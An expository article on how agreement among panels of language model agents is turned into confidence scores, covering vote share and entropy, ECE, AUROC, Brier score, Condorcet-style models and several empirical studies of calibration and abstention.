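# Calibration of Vote-Based Confidence in Panels of Language Model Agents

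## How votes become confidence scores and how the scores are graded

A panel of language model agents is a group of AI systems that answer the same question, with each answer counted as a vote. Each agent is one instance of a language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time by drawing each fragment from a probability distribution. The agents have different prompts or different underlying models, and each gives one answer. The panel's output is the majority answer, which here means the answer that more agents gave than any other, even if they are fewer than half of the panel. Most people would trust a five-to-zero vote more than a three-to-two vote, and many systems turn that intuition into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

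Researchers disagree about whether a vote-based confidence score should be treated as a probability. Some use the share of agreeing agents roughly as it is. Others hold that the score separates good answers from bad ones well enough but must be rescaled, using questions with known answers, before it can be read as the chance of being right. Still others argue that a vote count alone discards information that rescaling cannot recover. The dispute depends on what the scores are and how researchers grade them.

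### Who sits on the panel

The word "panel" covers several arrangements. In the simplest, one model answers the same question many times. The answers vary because the model draws its words at random, and the agreement among them is called self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, described this as a "self-ensemble" built on a single model. Strictly speaking, repeated samples under one prompt are not separate agents, but the same formulas apply to them.

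A panel can also consist of one model under different role prompts. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) prompts five copies of Qwen3.5-27B to answer independently as an analytical reasoner, a devil's advocate, an agent that leans on factual knowledge, one that answers by intuition and one that verifies step by step. Jiang also tests a mixed panel, replacing two of the five agents with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from another family. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine each of four models from four families with each of five prompting styles to make twenty agents. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) study panels of 5 to 17 models that act as judges, for example by picking the better of two candidate answers.

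In the three arrangements above, the agents work alone. In a fourth, they see each other's answers before the final vote. Huang and colleagues run their agents under several such communication patterns. In the "debate" pattern, every agent first answers alone, then reads all the other answers and may revise its own. In the "chain" pattern, the agents answer in turn, and each reads all the earlier answers first. The final vote works exactly as it does for independent agents.

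The formulas below ignore these differences and give a four-to-one vote the same score in every arrangement. It is fairly clear that such votes need not be equally reliable, because samples from one model share all of that model's gaps in knowledge, different models presumably share fewer, and agents that read each other's answers may copy them.

People mostly use the score to route answers. Huang and colleagues describe systems that accept high-confidence answers automatically and pass low-confidence ones to a human reviewer, and Ba and colleagues consider the same choice for their judges' verdicts. A system may also abstain, or return no answer. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) examines abstention in sorting IT support tickets, with agreement among several classifiers as one possible signal.

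Vote-based confidence is practical because it requires only the agents' answers. The main alternatives are the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, which many commercial interfaces do not expose, and the confidence a model states when asked, which Jiang notes tends to be too high.

### Where the signals came from

Both signals are older than today's panels, and vote entropy is much older. It comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples that a human should label for it. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed Query by Committee, which keeps several candidate models that all fit the labels collected so far and asks for a new label where the models disagree. Dagan and Engelson (1995) applied the idea to probabilistic models in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*. They drew the committee members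 at random from the models that the training data left plausible, and tested the method on tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on.

A year later, in 1996, Engelson and Dagan, in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*, measured the committee's disagreement by the entropy of its votes and called the measure vote entropy. The saving in human labour was large. With every example labelled, their tagger needed 98,000 ambiguous words to reach 92.6% accuracy; with the committee choosing the examples, it needed between 18,000 and 25,000. (A committee of just two members, where disagreement is a plain yes or no and nobody needs an entropy, did about as well.)

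Earlier work in active learning also used committee disagreement to send uncertain cases to a person, but the aim was to find out whether more training data would change a prediction, not whether the prediction was right. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999), a later paper by the same two researchers, illustrates the difference with coins of different colours. Four models estimate the probability that a red coin lands heads at 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. All four vote for heads, so the vote entropy is zero. Yet if those estimates are about right, the prediction "heads" fails in 40 to 45% of flips. Zero is the correct result for active learning, because further flips of the red coin would not change the prediction, but it would badly mislead someone who reads unanimity as near-certainty. Treating agreement as the chance of being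 correct therefore goes beyond the original idea and needs its own evidence.

Self-consistency also predates its use for confidence. Wang and colleagues introduced it to make answers more accurate. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled 40 such outputs for each question and kept the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's model PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, lead to the same answer more often than incorrect ones do.

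They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole output, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1%, compared with 74.4% for plain counting), because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all of its outputs. This is a decent reason to use plain counting, at least for that model.

In their additional experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the final answer correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They briefly suggested that this share could serve as an "uncertainty estimate".

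### From votes to a number

Let $K$ be the number of agents and $n_a$ the number of them that gave answer $a$. The vote share is the majority count divided by $K$:

$$s = \frac{\max_a n_a}{K}$$

It depends on the size of the winning group and on nothing else. Vote entropy takes in the whole spread of answers. With $p_a = n_a/K$ for the fraction of agents behind answer $a$, it is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

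where answers without votes contribute nothing. $H$ is zero when everybody agrees and grows as the votes spread out. Since it measures uncertainty, one has to turn it round to get a confidence. Jiang does so by dividing $H$ by its largest possible value for a question with $M$ answer options and subtracting the result from 1:

$$e = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

Call this the entropy score. For a vote of four to one between two options, $H$ is $0.8 \times 0.322 + 0.2 \times 2.322$, or 0.72. As $\log_2 2$ is 1, the entropy score is 0.28. Five agents and two options allow only three outcomes:

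| Votes | Vote share | Vote entropy (bits) | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The scores in the two columns fall in the same order, but a single dissenter lowers the score by 0.20 on one scale and by 0.72 on the other.

With more options the entropy score makes distinctions that the vote share does not. For five agents and four options:

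| Votes | Vote share | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Vote share treats 3–2 and 3–1–1 alike, and the entropy score puts 3–1–1 well below 3–2. Whether it separates them in the right direction is less obvious. The two dissenters in 3–1–1 do not even agree with each other, so the majority answer has no serious rival, and one could argue that it deserves more trust for that reason and not less. (In 2–2–1 there is no single majority answer, and the panel needs some rule for breaking the tie.)

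In larger panels, vote share and entropy score can rank the same two votes in opposite orders. With ten agents and four options, a 6–2–1–1 vote has a higher vote share than a 5–5 vote (0.60 against 0.50) but a lower entropy score (0.21 against 0.50).

The divisor is a convention that has changed over time. Engelson and Dagan divided by the logarithm of the number of committee members. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan switched to the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller, so that the measure reaches 1 when the members disagree as much as they can. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of options can keep the score above zero even when every agent disagrees. Five agents who give five different answers to a ten-option question still score 0.30. The same votes can also score differently on questions with different numbers of options, which affects comparisons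 of entropy scores when such questions are pooled. As the tables show, a 3–2 split scores 0.03 on a two-option question and 0.51 on a four-option one.

Computing these scores requires a way to tell when two agents have given the same answer. This is easy for multiple choice and arithmetic, but free text takes an extra step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to judge whether two responses mean the same thing. Each response in turn joins the first group whose first member the judge finds equivalent, or starts a new group if there is no match. The entropy over these groups, $H$, is the semantic entropy. The paper converts it into confidence with a different formula, $\exp(-H)$ with natural logarithms, which doesn't need a count of options. The confidence score therefore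 depends on the choice of formula as well as the entropy. Under this one, a 4–1 vote scores 0.61 and a 3–2 vote scores 0.51.

### What makes a score good

Grading a confidence score requires the score $c$ and a mark $y$ for each question, where $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that this is little data to ask for, since most benchmarks already supply $y$.

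A panel's confidence is normally compared with whether the majority answer is correct. Yu and colleagues instead compare confidence with the average correctness of all sampled answers, so a question on which 12 of 16 samples are right counts as 0.75 rather than as a success. Errors measured in these two ways are not directly comparable.

**Calibration** is the property that the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A score is calibrated if, among all the answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right:

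$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the score takes. Of the answers with a score of 0.8, eight in ten should be correct. If fewer are, the score is overconfident; if more are, it is underconfident. Calibration is a statement about groups of questions and does not settle whether any particular answer is right.

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups questions into bins by confidence and plots the fraction of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal, with overconfident bins below it and underconfident bins above.

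**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, condenses that picture into one number. With $N$ questions in all and $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the fraction of right answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the average confidence. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many questions each bin holds, and lower is better. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, but the choice affects the result. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the number and type of bins can change which of several methods comes out ahead.

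Grouping vote shares into bins can hide calibration errors, but this is less of a problem for small panels. A five-agent panel produces only a few distinct vote shares, so each can have its own bin. In larger panels, different vote shares can fall into the same bin. With 17 judges and two options, for example, 12/17 and 13/17 both fall between 0.7 and 0.8. If the panel is overconfident at one and underconfident at the other, the two errors partly cancel.

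A more serious weakness of ECE is that it doesn't measure whether confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a panel gets 70% of its questions right and attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. The scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but they don't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* reports a real example, using stated confidence instead of votes. GPT-4o-mini, shown a few worked examples, gave a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but classified only 45.9% of them correctly. A correction fitted on separate tickets changed every score to 0.480. This removed most of the calibration error, but the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

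**AUROC** measures that ability. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the quantity has a simpler description. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

Here $c^+$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^-$ is the confidence of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and a constant or random score gives 0.5.

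Many textbook definitions leave out the second term because finely graded scores rarely tie, but vote-based scores often do. In Jiang's data, the five agents were unanimous on about 41% of the 2,750 questions, and all of those questions have a vote share of 1 and an entropy score of 1. Neither signal can separate right answers from wrong ones within that group, so both have an AUROC of 0.5 there by construction.

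AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect miscalibration. Halving every confidence, for example, leaves it unchanged. ECE does not measure how well the scores rank answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than ECE for deployment. That seems right when a rule uses the confidence value itself, such as "accept if the chance of being correct is at least 95%". But a team that reviews the least certain fifth of each day's answers needs only the order of the scores.

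**The Brier score** is sensitive to both. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that no one can improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the true probability. Lin and colleagues cite a 1973 decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, in which the Brier score equals a reliability term (the squared distance from calibration), minus a resolution term (how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. A constant confidence score equal to the overall accuracy has a perfect reliability term of zero, but its resolution is also zero because it does not separate easy questions from hard ones.

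**Accuracy at a given coverage** is the measure closest to how people use these scores. Coverage is the fraction of questions on which the system keeps its answer after setting aside those with the lowest confidence. Accuracy at 50% coverage, for example, is the share of correct answers among the half with the highest confidence. Ba and colleagues report the error rate among the half of items with the lowest estimated risk. Jiang fixes the accuracy instead, at 90% or 95%, and reports how much of the data the system can answer. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage as its main measure, and also reports ECE and the Brier score.

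Ties are a problem here too, because a cut at 50% may fall inside a block of questions with the same score. Yu and colleagues average over all possible orders of the tied questions. Without a rule like this, the result depends on how the file happened to be sorted.

### Ten questions by hand

To illustrate the measures, suppose a panel of five agents answers ten questions with two options each. The agents vote 5–0 on four questions, and the majority answer is right on all four. They vote 4–1 on three questions and 3–2 on the other three, and the majority answer is right on two questions in each group. The panel therefore answers eight questions correctly and two incorrectly.

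AUROC compares each of the eight right answers with each of the two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs. A pair earns one point if the right answer has the higher confidence score and half a point if the two tie. Against the wrong answer with a 4–1 vote, the four unanimous right answers score higher, the two at 4–1 tie, and the two at 3–2 score lower, which gives $4 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 5$ points out of 8. Against the wrong answer with a 3–2 vote, six right answers score higher and two tie, which gives 7 points out of 8. The total is 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Vote share and entropy score put the ten questions in the same order, so both have this AUROC. Without the half points for ties, it would be 0.63.

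ECE needs the actual values. With ten equal-width bins, each type of vote has its own bin:

| Votes | Questions | Fraction right | Vote share | Gap | Entropy score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4–1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 3–2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

Weighting the gaps by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives an ECE of 0.06 for vote share and about 0.31 for the entropy score. Vote share is slightly overconfident at 4–1 and slightly underconfident at 3–2, while the entropy score is heavily underconfident at both. With two bins instead of ten, the ECE of vote share would drop to 0.02 because its two errors would fall in the same bin and largely cancel. The ECE of the entropy score would stay at 0.31.

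It helps to put a third score beside these, the constant 0.8, which equals the panel's overall accuracy:

| | Vote share | Entropy score | Constant 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy at 40% coverage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy at 70% coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The constant has a better ECE than vote share, though it carries no information about individual questions. Vote share has a slightly better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.16. In Murphy's decomposition, imperfect calibration adds 0.007 to vote share's Brier score and resolution subtracts 0.027, which accounts for the 0.02 difference.

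The coverage rows are the same for both vote-based scores because coverage, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. At 40% coverage, the system keeps the four unanimous questions and gets all of them right. At 50%, it adds one of the three 4–1 questions at random, and its expected accuracy is 0.93. At 70%, it adds all three and gets six of seven right.

However, the choice of score affects how many answers pass a fixed threshold. With the same fifty votes, an operator who accepts every answer scoring at least 0.75 would accept seven answers by vote share but only four by the entropy score.

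## The case that agreement can serve as confidence

The argument for treating agreement as confidence begins with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem in its modern form. If every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others, and $p$ is greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (for odd sizes, which rule out ties) and approaches 1.

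If each vote is like a toss of a loaded coin that gives the correct answer 70% of the time ($p = 0.7$), the fraction of correct votes over many tosses settles near 70%, well above the half needed for a majority. The majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 94% with thirteen.

Critics mostly dispute the independence condition, because voters who have seen the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake. If we assume independence for now, we can see how much confidence agreement would justify in the best case.

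### What a vote is worth in the best case

The jury theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. Someone who uses a panel's vote as a confidence score wants the probability that the majority is right given the observed count. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, Christian List (2004) distinguishes these two probabilities and derives the second from Bayes's theorem.

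Suppose that $h$ agents vote for answer A and $k$ agents vote for answer B, and that A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand. If A is right, then $h$ agents were right and $k$ were wrong, and the probability of such a vote is proportional to $p^h(1-p)^k$. If B is right, it is proportional to $(1-p)^h p^k$, with the same constant. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of A:

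$$\frac{p^h(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^h p^k} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

Each vote for A multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. Only the margin $m = h - k$ is left. Turned back into a probability, the odds become

$$\Pr(\text{majority right} \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{p^m}{p^m + (1-p)^m}$$

List credits this formula to Condorcet himself. It gives the following values for agents of three different accuracies:

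| Votes | Vote share | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 11–10 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

An 11–10 vote is exactly as strong evidence for the majority's answer as a 3–2 vote, although the majority's share is smaller. In List's more extreme example, a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 is more likely to be right than a unanimous jury of 12, because its margin is 14 rather than 12, if all the jurors are equally accurate.

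So even with ideal voters, vote share does not equal the probability of being right. For a panel of five independent agents with $p = 0.7$, vote share is too low by 0.10 at 3–2 and by 0.13 at 4–1, and slightly too high at 5–0. Weighted by how often each vote occurs, the ECE is about 0.10. The same panel's AUROC is about 0.74 if all questions are equally hard. No score based on those votes could do better, because the panel produces only three margins and many right and wrong answers tie. This is a useful reference point for AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.8 reported for real panels.

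The formula still supports much of how people use votes. In a panel of fixed size with two options, a higher vote share always means a higher margin, so vote share correctly ranks questions by how likely the majority answer is to be right. An operator who also knows $p$ can compute that probability directly.

Three complications limit this. One is that the two answers may not be equally likely to begin with. List's general version includes the prior probability $r$ that the majority's answer is right:

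$$\frac{r\,p^m}{r\,p^m + (1-r)(1-p)^m}$$

If a panel screens documents for a defect that one in ten has, $r$ is 0.1 for the verdict "defective". A 4–1 vote for that verdict by agents with $p = 0.7$ is then right only 59% of the time, compared with 93% in the table. Agents may also be better at recognizing one answer than the other, as a judge that rarely rejects anything would be. List shows that panel size then matters as well as the margin.

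The most interesting complication, I'd suggest to any reader inclined to dismiss vote share, is that nobody knows $p$ for a given question.

Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, start with all possible accuracies equally likely and use the vote to estimate how accurate the jurors are. Jury size then matters again, because a 507–493 split suggests that the jurors are barely better than chance, which weakens the verdict. If the possible accuracies run from 0.5 to 1, the probability that the majority is right is 0.67 for the 507–493 vote and 0.9999 for the 12–0 vote, which reverses List's ordering. For the votes in the table, it is 0.66 at 3–2, 0.89 at 4–1, 0.98 at 5–0 and 0.58 at 11–10. These values are much closer to vote share than those for $p = 0.7$ or $p = 0.9$. Someone who knows only that the agents are better than chance and err independently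 could therefore reasonably use vote share as a rough probability.

### Why good panels still disagree

People who run panels may worry that frequent disagreement means something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use Condorcet's model to work out how often an ideal panel would look divided. They count a panel as visibly split when at least two agents vote on each side, so a lone dissenter is not enough. For $K$ agents (at least four), with $q = 1 - p$, the probability of a visible split is

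$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp + q) - p^{K-1}(Kq + p)$$

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one agent is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. For any $p$ below 1, both approach zero as agents are added, so a large panel is almost certain to split. With 20 agents that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits visibly on about 61% of questions. Small panels also split often. Five agents with $p = 0.7$ vote 3–2 on 44% of questions.

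As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, at rates that depend on $p$. The chance of avoiding a split shrinks roughly like $p^K$, because nearly every agent has to be right. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{pq})^K$. These rates are equal when $p = 4q$, an accuracy of 0.8. Below 0.8, a split becomes at least as likely as a correct majority once the panel is large enough, which first happens at 6 agents for $p = 0.6$, 14 for $p = 0.7$ and 32 for $p = 0.75$. At 0.8 or above, a split is always less likely than a correct majority.

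The crossover is easy to misread. Dissent alone doesn't show that a panel has failed, because a split panel can still be right. With 14 agents and $p = 0.7$, the panel is both split and right 89% of the time.

In the same model, as the panel grows, vote share approaches $p$ while the majority's accuracy approaches 1. A very large panel of independent agents with $p = 0.7$ would show a vote share of about 0.70 on almost every question and answer almost all of them correctly. Adding more such agents therefore improves the answers but makes vote share less calibrated, with its ECE rising from 0.10 with five agents towards 0.30.

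The size of a split is still evidence about the question at hand. With 14 agents and $p = 0.7$, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before the votes come in, but an 8–6 vote lowers this to 84.5%. How often a panel splits is much less informative, because agents who are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as agents who are right 70% of the time. These results are mathematical, and Sasahara and colleagues did not test them on votes from real models.

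### When vote share is itself a probability

In Condorcet's model, every vote adds evidence about the truth. Repeated samples from one language model can work differently. If each sample is drawn from a calibrated distribution over answers, an answer's vote share can serve directly as the probability that it is correct. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in 70% of its samples and "Sydney" in 30%. Its distribution is calibrated if, among all the questions on which its most common answer has a 70% share, that answer is right 70% of the time. More samples then measure the distribution more precisely, but they add no evidence about which city is the capital.

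The two models assign very different probabilities to the majority being right. If 100 independent jurors with $p = 0.7$ split 70–30, the margin of 40 makes the majority practically certain to be right. If the 100 votes are draws from a calibrated distribution, the probability is 0.70. The difference comes from the questions the language model gets wrong, where the right answer has at most 30% of the distribution and Condorcet's requirement that $p$ exceed one half fails. On those questions, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely.

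Even when a model's answer distribution is calibrated, the vote share from a few samples overstates accuracy on average. Suppose a model splits 70–30 between two answers, and the leading one is right 70% of the time. With five samples, the majority answer's vote share averages 0.75, but that answer is right only 63% of the time because the model's less likely answer sometimes wins the vote. This error disappears as the number of samples grows.

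Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a language model's calibrated distribution over answers is a by-product of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection. The penalty in this training, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

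Nakkiran and colleagues group sampled responses by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting probability away from its leading answer on those questions. With two possible answers, and counting only the choice between them, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining works by making such reductions, so a well-trained model should have no simple ones left.

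The full argument has three steps, and the support for them is uneven:

- Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The adjustments they consider raise or lower the probability of all responses in the largest group, by an amount that depends only on that group's current share.
- They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Earlier theoretical work on neural networks supports a weaker version of this.
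- They argue that the adjustment is easy when the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. A model writes from left to right, so to make "Canberra" answers less likely overall it has to start adjusting at the first word. They prove that a small addition to the model could make the adjustment if those predictions were available, but not that training would find it.

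To be calibrated, a model only has to predict which answers it is likely to give, without having to identify the right one. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, should therefore break calibration on hard problems, because the model can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, should also put calibration at risk when it uses rewards instead of the cross-entropy loss. For example, if a model is rewarded for each right answer and its best guess has a 60% chance of being right, it gets the most reward by always giving that guess. The guess's vote share then rises to 1, while its chance of being right stays at 60%.

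Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models from four families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were selected to be hard for OpenAI's models of the time. They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

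On all four datasets, nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, and model size made little difference. Calibration error also did not fall as accuracy rose, so vote share was about as reliable a probability for weak models as for strong ones.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. A comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model isolates the cause fairly well. The versions were the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses with the cross-entropy loss, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the responses raters preferred. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

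Chain-of-thought prompting instead made base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead, so its vote share was too low. This looks much more like Condorcet's jurors than like draws from a calibrated belief, because many separate attempts were each fairly error-prone, but the wrong answers were scattered while the correct ones agreed. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Knowing how a model was trained and prompted is therefore not enough to predict whether its vote share will be too high or too low.

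Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, the models whose answers were easiest to predict this way had the lowest calibration error. In the chain-of-thought cases, answers were hard to predict and calibration error was high.

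This is the best evidence that agreement can be used as a probability without adjustment, and it covers an impressive range of models and datasets. But its conditions exclude most panels in use, whose agents are usually instruction-tuned and often reason before they answer. The result also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions, where the training text is often wrong.

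They also studied one model at a time, and a panel of calibrated agents may not itself be calibrated. Suppose two agents answer questions with two options. The first always answers correctly on half the questions, and its votes split evenly between the options on the rest. The second does the same with the halves swapped. Each agent is perfectly calibrated. If a large panel draws half its votes from each, the right answer gets 75% of the votes on every question, and the majority is always right. The vote share therefore understates the panel's accuracy by 25 percentage points, because each agent is reliable on the questions where the other's votes split.

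### Agreement as a filter

Sending uncertain answers to a person requires only a good ranking, not a probability, and most of the evidence from working systems concerns ranking.

The simplest filter is a voting threshold. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask many copies of one model the same question and return an answer only if at least $k$ of them agree on it. They call the share of questions answered "yield" and the accuracy of those answers "trust".

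They tested this on arithmetic with Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, which had to answer without showing its work. As the threshold rose, trust rose from 0.61 to 0.88 on multiplication and from 0.48 to 0.65 on expressions with several operations. They then had the smaller Llama-3-8B extract three facts from 500 clinical notes about heart patients. Trust rose from 0.94 to 0.98 for the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out, from 0.85 to 0.94 for the severity of a narrowed mitral valve, and from 0.70 to 0.93 for the severity of a leaking one.

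Voting was no more accurate than a single copy in the arithmetic tests without written reasoning, and at most four percentage points more accurate on the clinical notes. Most of the benefit came from withholding answers when too few copies agreed. But a useful filter can still be far from a calibrated score. On the arithmetic expressions with several operations, about a third of the answers that passed a strict vote were wrong.

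Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues offer a model of why this happens. They describe each question by two numbers. Its deceptiveness $\delta$ is the tendency to draw agents towards one particular wrong answer, and its bewilderment $\eta$ is the tendency to scatter them over many others. An agent gives the right answer with probability $(1-\eta)(1-\delta)$ and the tempting wrong one with probability $(1-\eta)\delta$. If the panel is unanimous on one of these two answers, the probability that it is right is

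$$\frac{(1-\delta)^n}{(1-\delta)^n + \delta^n}$$

for $n$ agents. Bewilderment cancels out, and what remains is the margin formula with $p = 1 - \delta$ and $m = n$. Scattered errors make agreement rarer without making it less reliable. When $\delta$ is above one half, on the other hand, a large panel settles on the wrong answer, and a stricter threshold makes matters worse. Thresholds raise trust across a whole set of questions as long as most of the questions that produce strong agreement are not deceptive.

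Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, observed that a model may consistently repeat a wrong answer under one wording of a question and give the right answer under another. So their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, creates five agents from one model and asks each a different question that depends on the same fact. The agents then compare answers in pairs and may change them. The final score is the entropy of their answers, with less weight for agents that changed their answer often. These final answers aren't independent votes, because the agents have read some of each other's answers by then.

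The variation between wordings was large. Feng and colleagues looked at the questions on which all five agents eventually agreed on the right answer. This agreement suggests that the model had the knowledge, but between 11% and 33% of the agents' initial answers to these questions were wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

Across all of Feng and colleagues' data, DiverseAgentEntropy had an AUROC of 0.833 with Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy from five samples of the original question. With Llama-3-70B, the figures were 0.713 and 0.694. They call the method "more calibrated" on this basis, but AUROC measures only ranking, and their main results don't include ECE.

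The gain carries over to abstention. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the more lenient version of their rule abstained on 14.2% of questions and was correct on 85.2% of the rest. Ordinary self-consistency, which required three of five samples to agree, abstained on 12.9% and was correct on 82.3% of the rest. The AUROC with Claude was lowest (0.624) on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make many questions deceptive in the sense above. On a sample of 50 questions that the model definitely couldn't answer, the agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 10% of the time. On most of the others, they either failed to agree or agreed that they didn't know.

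A different model can also provide the second opinion. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared a model's answer with that of a second model, the checker, and used agreement between the two as the score. This is the smallest possible panel of different models. They set it against semantic entropy from ten samples of the first model. The mean AUROCs were as follows (MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects):

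| Dataset | Agreement with a checker | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.756 | 0.611 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA, without one | 0.789 | 0.804 |
| GSM8K | 0.898 | 0.728 |

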